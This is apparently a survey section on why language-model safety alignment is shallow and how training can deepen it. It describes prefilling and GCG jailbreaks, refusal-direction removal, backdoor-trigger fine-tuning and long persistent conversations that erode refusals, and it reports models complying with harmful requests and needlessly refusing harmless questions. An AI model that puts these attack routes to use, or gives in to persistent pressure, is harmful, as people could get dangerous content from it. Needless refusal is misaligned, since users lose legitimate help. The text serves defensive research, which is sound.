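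*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* examines training to explain why alignment mainly changes the first few tokens, whereas the accounts based on evidence start from a finished model. The paper assumes that a base model can already continue a refusal once one has begun, so safety training has little left to change in how the model predicts later tokens.

The paper's formal assumption is that, after some position $t_c$ in a response, the base model gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. This applies to the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data. The argument then has four steps:

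1. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes to the scores behind its prediction barely change the probabilities.
2. The gradient of the prediction is therefore small too. It is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. Supervised training and DPO both add up contributions from all positions, so the positions after $t_c$ contribute little.
4. One training step leaves the later predictions almost as certain as before. The same reasoning then applies to the next step, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$.

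According to the theorem, training changes the early predictions and leaves the later ones close to the base model's. If someone supplies a harmful opening longer than $t_c$, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. On 256 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave higher probabilities to later tokens than to the first few, in both refusals and harmful answers, but the later probabilities averaged only around 0.5. The paper calls this result a "soft" version of the assumption and reasonably points out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

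The proof does not apply to the soft version. The factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.14 when $\epsilon=0.01$, which is a real restriction, but it is 1 when $\epsilon=0.5$, and every possible prediction satisfies that bound. A token with a probability of 0.5 still produces about half the largest possible gradient for its own score, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of near-certain and surprising tokens, in which case the theorem might hold at some positions and fail at others.

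The theorem also requires the total change to the model during training to stay below a fixed cap, so the more steps there are, the smaller each must be. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, standard DPO strongly suppressed tokens well into an unsafe answer, even though the theorem covers DPO and predicts little change there. This may be because the training exceeded the cap. Once it had begun to lower the probability of the later tokens, their gradients would have grown.

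### Other explanations from training

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that later tokens are predictable. It analyses training that scores whole replies for harm and penalises the model for moving away from its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal at position $t$ depends on how much the choice of that token changes $h_t$.

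Suppose a model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and then always complies, and otherwise begins with "I" and always refuses. The expected harm is 0.9 before the first token and either 1 or 0 after it, and no later token changes it. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon and proves that the harm score produces no gradient beyond it. When the harm score has only a weak influence on training, the divergence from the base model at each position should shrink with that position's influence on harm, as in the curves that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured.

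Young's result explains why this kind of training doesn't teach recovery. If a model never recovers, there are no recoveries to reward. But the gradient is exactly zero only if the opening determines the outcome with certainty. The prediction about divergence also assumes that each position has its own parameters. Real models use the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening can change later predictions too.

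Replies that become harmful late could distinguish the two theories. If one word at position 200 makes a harmless-looking answer harmful, Young's theory predicts a strong training signal there, while the consistency theory predicts one only if that word was hard for the base model to predict. The peak in divergence near the written decision in *ShallowDefend* looks more like Young's prediction, but the measurement was weak.

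Young also derives a possible remedy, an extra penalty when a model fails to favour words such as "Sorry" after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to the penalty is to raise the log-odds of those words by a fixed amount. An increase of 5, for example, would raise their probability from 1% to 60%. This doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a model could still write "Sorry" and carry on with the harmful answer.

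Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame weak gradients, but for different reasons, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that the training signal for later tokens must pass through longer chains of computation, and that early tokens matter more because they affect everything after them. Their argument is plausible but unproven, and their evidence concerns the models' predictions more than the gradients.

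Their comparison of harmful and harmless prompts fills a gap in the earlier measurements. They counted the tokens that a base model rated as more likely than an aligned model did. After harmful prompts with adversarial openings, the count fell from about 45 near the start of the reply to 35 later on. After harmless prompts, it fell from about 30 to 25, so some of the decline is unrelated to safety. Most of these tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, which makes the count a poor measure of danger.

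Bach and colleagues also penalized each of these tokens during generation, in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred it. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most general tests changed by less than two points. Because the penalty only amplifies existing differences between the two models, safety training must have changed the later predictions in a useful direction, but by too little to stop the harmful reply.

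The training data could also be responsible. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the differences between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated in the early tokens. A model trained on such data would learn mostly how to begin a response, even if the gradient were equally strong at every position.

### How the accounts compare with the experiments

The two accounts that treat examples as evidence, one from Wolf and colleagues and the other from Arora and colleagues, explain why harmful examples made harmful answers more likely in the many-shot experiments. They also explain why harmless examples reduced this effect in multimodal models, since those examples are evidence for the good pattern. They explain less well why Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer misaligned replies after 64 examples of reckless advice than after 8. If there are only two patterns,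 more examples that match the bad one can never lower its weight. A third pattern, such as "someone is testing the assistant", could explain the drop, but the theory becomes hard to refute if a new pattern can be added after each unexpected result.

The order of examples is a clearer problem for the Bayesian law, which counts examples but ignores their position. In the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a single refusal protected the model far better when it came after the harmful examples than before them. To account for this, the law would need a term that gives much more weight to recent evidence.

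Evidence from prefilling favours the consistency account, which explains why a model continues a harmful opening and why harmful text inserted after part of a refusal worked about as well. The account also fits the finding that refusals return when the assistant header is re-inserted. An account based on evidence could explain this only if the header itself were strong evidence of good behaviour. But the consistency account concerns the current reply and does little to explain why bad examples in earlier turns matter.

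All of these accounts have difficulty explaining the effect of filler text. In Llama 3.1 70B, mock-Latin filler made a jailbreak more successful than harmful examples did. Filler ought to be about as probable in a conversation with a good assistant as in one with a bad assistant, so it should not change the odds between the two. Perhaps long filler is slightly more probable under the bad part of the mixture, and the small differences add up over 128,000 tokens. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of the model to behave well and another to behave badly, then comparing the probabilities the two copies assign to the filler.

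Padding with random tokens made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more and Grok 4 Fast refuse less, and none of the accounts predicts that the same padding would have opposite effects on different models. Their formulas include the number of examples, the probability of the text and the position within the reply, but not how well a model can still find and use a request after 100,000 tokens. That ability varies between models and affects both refusing and complying, so a theory of padding would probably have to include it.

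## Training experiments that extend refusal beyond the first tokens

Young's theory and the consistency account both predict that ordinary safety training teaches a model little about recovering once a harmful reply has begun. Researchers can test this by also training a model to refuse at later positions. If the model becomes much harder to push into harmful replies, the lack of this training was probably part of the problem. The test needs a comparison with ordinary safety training on the same data, because any extra training on refusals might make a model more cautious.

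### Recovery examples

The prefilling tests showed that a model can be safe only because it rarely starts a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wanted the rest of such an answer to stay unlikely too, however many of its tokens were already in place. To train for this, they built recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The training objective is

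$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards only the refusal that follows the harmful opening. The second term, in which $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the model's own earlier answer to it, discourages changes in normal behaviour. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. $k$ was zero half of the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100.

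They applied this as extra training to Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows attack success rates before and after the training. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that, when added after the request, makes the model more likely to begin its response agreeably.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
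| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The attacks in the last four rows use no prefilled text, so the training helped against attacks it did not imitate. This would be expected if those attacks also work by getting the model to start a compliant reply. After training, the model also diverged more from its base model at the later tokens of harmful answers.

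*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* compared this approach with ordinary safety training. In its insertion tests, Llama 2 7B Chat remained easy to derail after further training on plain refusals, but not after training on the same requests and refusals with harmful openings added. Since only the openings differed, this is good evidence that the model had lacked practice at recovering.

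*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Bach and colleagues, reports another test of recovery examples on the same model. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of GCG attacks fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. The size of the GCG drop is uncertain because the original model's GCG figure had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

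### Longer openings and later positions

Qi and colleagues tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well within the 100-token maximum in their training recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 9B retrained with this method, and after 500 harmful tokens it refused in only 47% to 61% of cases. The training therefore still had an effect at five times the recipe's maximum length, but a much weaker one. Zhang and colleagues describe the likely outcome as an arms race between deeper attacks and deeper training. Re-inserting the assistant header, which needs no training, restored more refusals at 500 tokens.

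Refusal can weaken soon after the length used in training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with openings of exactly 50 tokens. Prefilling attacks then succeeded 4.2% of the time with 50 tokens, 20.6% with 75 and 29.0% with 100.

Recovery examples also always put the harmful text at the start of the reply. The same paper proposes a method that covers other positions, modelled on adversarial training, in which a model practises on the hardest cases that a search can find. For each request, the method places 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random points in a normal refusal and scores each resulting text $\tau$:

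$$\Phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\ln P(h_{\text{next}}\mid\tau)-\max_j\frac{1}{|r_j|}\ln P(r_j\mid\tau)$$

The first term is the average log-probability per token of the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for whichever of four short refusals is most likely under the model. A high score means that the model assigns much higher probability per token to continuing the harmful answer than to refusing. Training then uses the highest-scoring text and rewards the model for returning to the refusal.

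The table compares this worst-case training with recovery examples, using harmful text of 50 and 100 tokens.

| Model and training | After part of a refusal, 50 | After part of a refusal, 100 | At the start, 50 | At the start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, recovery examples | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, worst case | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recovery examples | 23.7% | 35.3% | 4.2% | 29.0% |
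| Llama 3.1 8B, worst case | 2.5% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recovery examples | 17.0% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, worst case | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 29.2% |

Worst-case training worked far better than recovery examples against harmful text placed later in the reply. Against harmful text at the start, it worked about as well as recovery examples in Llama 2, as well or better in Llama 3.1, and worse in Gemma. In each model, the method that trained on harmful text at a given position usually protected that position best, which suggests that the models learned something narrower than a general tendency to stop harmful text. An obvious next step would be to train on a mix of both kinds of example.

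The worst-case method also cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. The 34.5% is for the original chat model, so the drop doesn't show whether searching for the worst position helped more than ordinary recovery examples would have.

### Ranks as well as probabilities

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, identifies a different weakness in training on recovery examples. The trained model gives refusal words a high probability after a harmful opening, but harmful continuations remain among its 20 most likely next tokens. Someone who controls token selection could therefore still obtain harmful text, which is mainly a concern for open-weight models.

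The training objective helps explain why these continuations remain. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the first token of a refusal and 0.05% to a harmful token, making the harmful token the second choice. Ordinary sampling would pick it about once in 2,000 tries. The gradient that pushes down a competing token's score equals that token's probability, here 0.0005, so further training barely lowers the harmful token's rank.

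The paper's remedy, PRESTO, penalizes the model's attention to the harmful opening. With little attention on the opening, the model presumably predicts the next token much as it would at the start of a reply, where harmful words rank low. Across three open models, PRESTO lowered the average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a harmful answer is, by a factor of up to 4.7.

### Refusal that does not depend on one signal

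Two other methods change the model's refusal mechanism instead of lengthening the openings used in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, presents DeepRefusal, which randomly removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend this idea. They observe that removing a single direction disables refusal in many models, even when other directions are also involved. They call such models fail-open, because a partial failure leads to compliance. Their method tries to make models fail-closed by repeating three steps ten times:

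1. Find a direction that currently controls refusal.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions found earlier, from the activations on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, so the model had learned at least one way of refusing that did not depend on them. In a version that removed only the latest direction at each round, the rate reached 97%.

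None of this training included harmful openings, so prefilling tests whether the protection extends to a new situation. Across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average success rate of prefilling fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Llama 3 8B still complied in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases, so the other four models averaged about 6%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefilled text. Even ten backup signals would help little if none of them became active after a reply had started to comply, but nobody has checked whether this happens in Llama 3.

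*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also leaves out recovery examples. Its staged version of DPO counts a pair of answers as easy if the untrained model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training runs through three stages of increasing difficulty, introduces harder pairs gradually within each stage, and resets the reference model (the version DPO compares the model with) between stages.

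The table shows prefilling success rates for models whose built-in refusals had been removed before training.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Three stages, gradual order within each | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Resetting the reference lets a model move further from its starting point, but this alone doesn't explain the gain, because the random-order version (third row) had the same resets and did less well. The paper credits the gain to stronger suppression of unsafe tokens deep in the response. However, suppression increased at nearly every position, including the first, and the models also gave fewer harmful answers without any prefilling. The deeper suppression may have caused the better prefilling results, or both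 may reflect stronger safety training overall.

### Safety checks learned during pretraining

All these methods modify a model after pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) intervene during pretraining. They split each training document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier wrote a short label after each passage, marking it as safe or naming the kind of harm. They put the end-of-text token after each unsafe label, and added the same labels to the data for later assistant training. The resulting model checks its own reply every few sentences and can stop at each check.

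The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model trained with labels resisted prefilling and GCG attacks better than a standard model and better than SafeLM, a model of the same size trained on data in which unsafe text had been filtered and rewritten. It also did better than a model trained with the labels only during assistant training. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with that model's 80.4%, although slightly more of its warnings were false.

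A smaller experiment in an artificial medical world tested whether clean data alone would prevent harmful answers. The models learned which invented drugs cause which outcomes, and an answer counted as harmful only if it told a user how to cause a bad outcome. After all such text was removed, prefilling attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the models could work backwards from what they had learned about side effects. Removing every mention of bad outcomes brought the success rate close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. With labels, the success rate was 7.6% and accuracy was 75%.

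The protection depended on who controlled the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 7.0% of requests, while the standard model and SafeLM exceeded 75%. But in this test, the company hosting the model could add 30 of its own training examples to the user's data and make each reply begin with a safety check. Without these measures, the rate was 79.5%. Li and colleagues therefore present the method as a defence for companies that offer fine-tuning on their own servers, and say that it fails for models whose weights are public.

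### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

If a few early tokens carry most of a model's safety, protecting them should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing how a model learns from a user's fine-tuning data. For each token in the data, let $\rho_t$ be the probability the model now gives it divided by the probability the original aligned model gave it. Their objective multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by

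$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as a token becomes likelier than it was in the aligned model. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly it shrinks, and was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become 100 times likelier, the weight is 0.18 at the first position, 0.0002 at the next four and 0.77 after that. Training can therefore hardly change how the model's responses begin, though the model can learn new content after the opening almost freely.

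The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning. In the backdoor test, the data trained the model to comply only when the request contained a trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
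| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Earlier measurements had shown that harmful fine-tuning changes the first tokens most, but not that those changes removed the refusals. This experiment comes closer to showing that they did, since blocking most of the early change preserved most of the refusals. The constrained models also learned harmless tasks nearly as well as usual, except that Llama 2 reached 37.4% instead of 41.7% on school mathematics problems.

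The constraint on early tokens did much worse in a later test. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. They compared the constraint with their own method, PACT, which protects particular tokens at every position. They compared an aligned model with its base model and chose the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most across refusals, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT keeps the relative probabilities of these tokens close to those of the original aligned model and leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely unconstrained.

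| Model | Harmful replies: ordinary | Harmful replies: early tokens protected | Harmful replies: PACT | Maths score: ordinary | Maths score: early tokens protected | Maths score: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 44.2% |
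| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Qwen had scored 56.6% in mathematics before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with its early tokens protected taught it nothing useful and still made it unsafe. The harmful replies were answers to HarmBench requests. On StrongREJECT requests, the same model's rate of harmful replies was only 10.9%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the test. The difference from the original results may also come from the amount of training, because this run had about 7,500 updates and five times as many harmful examples, and the constraint only slows changes to the early tokens.

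PACT's success is weaker evidence for spreading protection across the reply than it first appears. In a test of its components on a news classification task, protecting the whole vocabulary left a harmful reply rate of 73.0%. Restricting protection to the 50 tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from correcting the aligned model used for comparison, whose tendency to refuse is weakened by a harmful request and answer. Wang and colleagues partly replaced its predictions with ones made without seeing the user's request. Limiting this correction mostly to the early part of the reply had little effect on safety.

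### Needless refusals and lost ability

Qi and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on recovery examples did little harm to its other abilities. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining Gemma 2 9B did not increase needless refusals. The retrained model declined 12.8% of harmless questions with alarming wording, compared with 14.0% for the original.

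Coalson and Hong's tests on five models gave less favourable results. The table shows the share of 50 such harmless questions from the XSTest set that each model answered, and its score out of 10 for the quality of longer conversations.

| Model | Answered: original | Answered: recovery examples | Answered: fail-closed | Quality: original | Quality: recovery examples | Quality: fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
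| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Training on recovery examples made three of the models refuse most of the harmless questions. Gemma 2 9B refused none of them, but it scored 16 points lower on general reasoning tests. The researchers used published models where they existed and otherwise followed the recommended settings, which Qi and colleagues had developed on Llama 2. Tuning the settings for each model might reduce the damage. The fail-closed method also had an advantage in the comparison because its training included 200 other questions from XSTest.

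Training can target needless refusals directly. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts recovery training to models that reason before answering. Half of its training examples begin with misleading reasoning, which leans towards compliance for harmful requests and towards refusal for harmless ones. The reasoning for harmless requests comes from an overly cautious model. The model being trained has to overrule the misleading reasoning in both cases, so it can't succeed by learning to refuse whenever its reasoning has gone wrong.

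### Attacks and topics outside the training data

That paper uses the same procedure to write the misleading openings for training and for testing. A good result would therefore show that the model had learned to handle openings written that way, but not that it could handle others.

The curriculum study ran a more demanding test by sorting requests by type of harm. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training requests accounted for 39% of the test requests. On these, the staged method gave harmful answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 29.7% for standard DPO. On the common types, the rates were 4.4% and 16.5%. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training requests, they were 3.8% and 24.2%. The gains therefore extended to subjects that were rare in training. However, the requests were plainly worded, and a new kind of attack may be harder to handle than a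 new subject.

Coalson and Hong tested models trained with recovery examples against six kinds of jailbreak, none of which prefilled the reply. The average success rate fell from 14.2% to 2.2% in Llama 2 7B and from 40.9% to 2.6% in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B. When an attack could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request, its success rate fell from 82% to 12% in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 98% to 58% in Llama 2 7B.

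Gemma 2 9B did worst against an attack that disguises the wording of the request. The attack succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. Coalson and Hong found that it reduced activity along the retrained model's refusal direction by 96%. When they restored that activity while the model wrote its reply, the success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random direction of the same strength left it at 80%. The retrained model still relied on a single refusal direction, and training with harmful openings had not protected it against an attack that suppressed activity along that direction.

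## Observations of long conversations and deployed systems

The experiments described so far changed the context deliberately, and many tried to change one property at a time. In an ordinary conversation, several properties change together because each exchange lengthens the context, adds another of the model's own answers and leaves the first request further back. Researchers have started to let such conversations run and score every reply, and developers have published some results about their own systems.

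### A persistent simulated user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user pursuing a harmful request while a second copy answered. They tested three open models on two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. They told the simulated user to persist, but it used no disguised wording or other jailbreak technique. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

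They measured depth in messages, starting from zero at the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For short conversations, they generated two versions of every message, which gave 2,048 paths to depth 11, and repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long ones, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of safe replies.

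| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came over the first six replies, when the average of the six rows fell from 96% to 49%. It then fell to 31% over the next 45. These are rates for single replies at each depth, so they don't fall merely because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail.

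The samples are smaller than the number of paths suggests. Each first-reply figure for the short conversations is based on 20 replies, and a model that is safe 90% of the time would still give 20 safe replies in a row about 12% of the time. The 2,048 paths in a tree also share their early messages, so one early concession can affect half of them. Neither problem could explain a decline this large in all six rows.

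Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. Many of the early ones were unsafe, but the share of safe messages generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. The model's replies still kept getting less safe, so openly harmful wording in the latest message can't fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions still in the context make further concessions more likely. They also warn that a message can look safe and still serve the harmful goal. For example, a request to continue looks harmless in isolation even when it follows half a set of dangerous instructions.

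The simulated user adds another uncertainty because it had the same safety training as the model it was pressing, and may have drifted out of its hostile role as the conversation went on. A human user might have kept up the pressure, changed tactics or given up.

Length need not have any effect of its own to produce falling curves like these. Suppose that a model that has just refused gives in at the next turn with probability $p$, and one that has just given in goes back to refusing with probability $r$. If $s_t$ is the share of safe replies at turn $t$, then

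$$s_{t+1}=(1-p)\,s_t+r\,(1-s_t)$$

Starting from $s_1=1$, with $p=0.18$ and $r=0.05$, the share of safe replies is 43% at the sixth reply and 22% at the 51st, which matches Llama's results on the medical request. The two probabilities stay constant, so the whole decline comes from concessions that tend to last. Two adjustable numbers can fit many pairs of results, so the match isn't evidence that Llama works this way. The share in this example levels off after about 20 replies, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of their long conversations. Explaining that later decline would require an addition, such as a chance of giving in that grows with the context.

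The study covers only two requests and uses one automatic judge, with no human labels to check it. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly hostile conversation around each reply may affect the judge's verdicts, so part of the decline could come from the scoring. They describe their results as a proof of concept and do not attribute the decline to length alone. A useful comparison would be a conversation of 100 harmless messages followed by the same harmful request.

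### Later replies that refuse too much

Conversations can also get worse without becoming more harmful. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models respond to children aged 7 to 11. In one scenario, a child hears older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase, asks what it means, then asks innocent follow-up questions that push towards an explanation unsuitable for the child's age.

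They ran 100 scenarios with each of 13 models, for five exchanges per scenario. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, played the child, and its refusal direction was suppressed so that it would ask about sensitive subjects. Human raters judged 70% of a sample of its questions clearly childlike and 4% not childlike, and found minor problems in the rest. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities: safe content, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries.

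Average scores fell as the conversations went on. They fell fastest for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, while the stronger models' scores stayed nearly level. Arif and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, especially in the Llama family, and found no general increase in harmful content. A classifier that only labels replies safe or unsafe would probably have labeled many of those refusals safe.

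Llama 3.2 3B did badly in both studies, but declined in different ways. It complied more often in later turns with the persistent adult-style user, whereas the Llama models tended to fall back on unhelpful refusals with the simulated child. More turns therefore don't always change a model's behavior in the same way. The follow-up questions were also designed to become more difficult, so some extra caution may have been appropriate, and the effect of the turn number can't be separated from the effect of the question.

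The largest reported figure is a "peak quality drop" of 0.959 points. This measure subtracts the lowest of the four later scores from the first score, so it tends to be positive even when nothing gets worse. If scores varied randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected drop would be about 0.5. The trend across all five turns is better evidence, and it also shows a decline. Telling the models that the user was a child raised their scores but didn't significantly slow the decline.

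### Reliance on earlier answers

If earlier concessions make later ones more likely, models should also carry other features of their old answers forward. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using ordinary requests from logs of real chatbot conversations. They kept each user's message fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could read. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers.

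- Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text, and shortened the typical new answer by about a quarter.
- Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything.
- Keeping the user's messages but removing all the model's answers lowered quality modestly.
- Removing the whole history lowered it substantially.

These reductions did so little damage partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation.

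Huang and colleagues then looked for errors that models had carried over from earlier answers, which they call context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code that analyzed data with one method and later asked to switch to another. With the earlier answer in the context, the model copied a setting that belonged to the first method, which introduced a bug. Without that answer, it wrote correct code.

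To estimate how often errors carry over from earlier in a conversation, researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 generated in 150 real conversations. It flagged such errors in 104 replies (14.3%), spread across 59 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 followed the content or style of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something different.

They next took the 96 replies flagged for the three most common kinds of error and replaced every earlier answer in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length, leaving the user's messages unchanged. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the checker found none of these errors.

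| Type of error | Flagged with the earlier answers | Still flagged with filler instead |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier answer over the new instruction | 39 | 0 |
| Reused wrong code | 30 | 0 |
| Repeated a false fact | 27 | 0 |

Because the context was equally long in both conditions, length alone can't explain these errors. But the fall to zero makes the effect look more clear-cut than it is. The checker checked for errors copied from an earlier answer, and the filler contained none to copy. The test also reran only the flagged replies, some of which might have been correct on a second attempt even with the original history. Huang and colleagues report no control for this. The test also doesn't show whether filler caused new mistakes in other replies.

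A mathematics test gives broader evidence because it counted all wrong answers. Users revealed the details of a problem over several messages, and the models often tried to solve it too early. Removing the models' earlier answers partly restored their accuracy. Sometimes a model invented a detail in an early answer and kept using it.

The earlier answers had this effect even when other models had written them. The main tests used logged replies from other chatbots, which the chat format presented as the current model's own. In one of the filler tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for having written "unrelated garbage text" earlier in the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that text has more influence when the format marks it as the model's own, although Huang and colleagues didn't try presenting the same answers under another role.

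These tests make it more plausible that a concession could persist as a coding mistake does, but none of them involved harmful requests. A direct test would replace the unsafe replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations with refusals or neutral text and measure whether the model became safe again.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI described a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

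OpenAI's statement is important evidence that the problem occurs outside experiments, because the company can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. But OpenAI gave no failure rates and didn't explain how it had separated the effect of length from other causes. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

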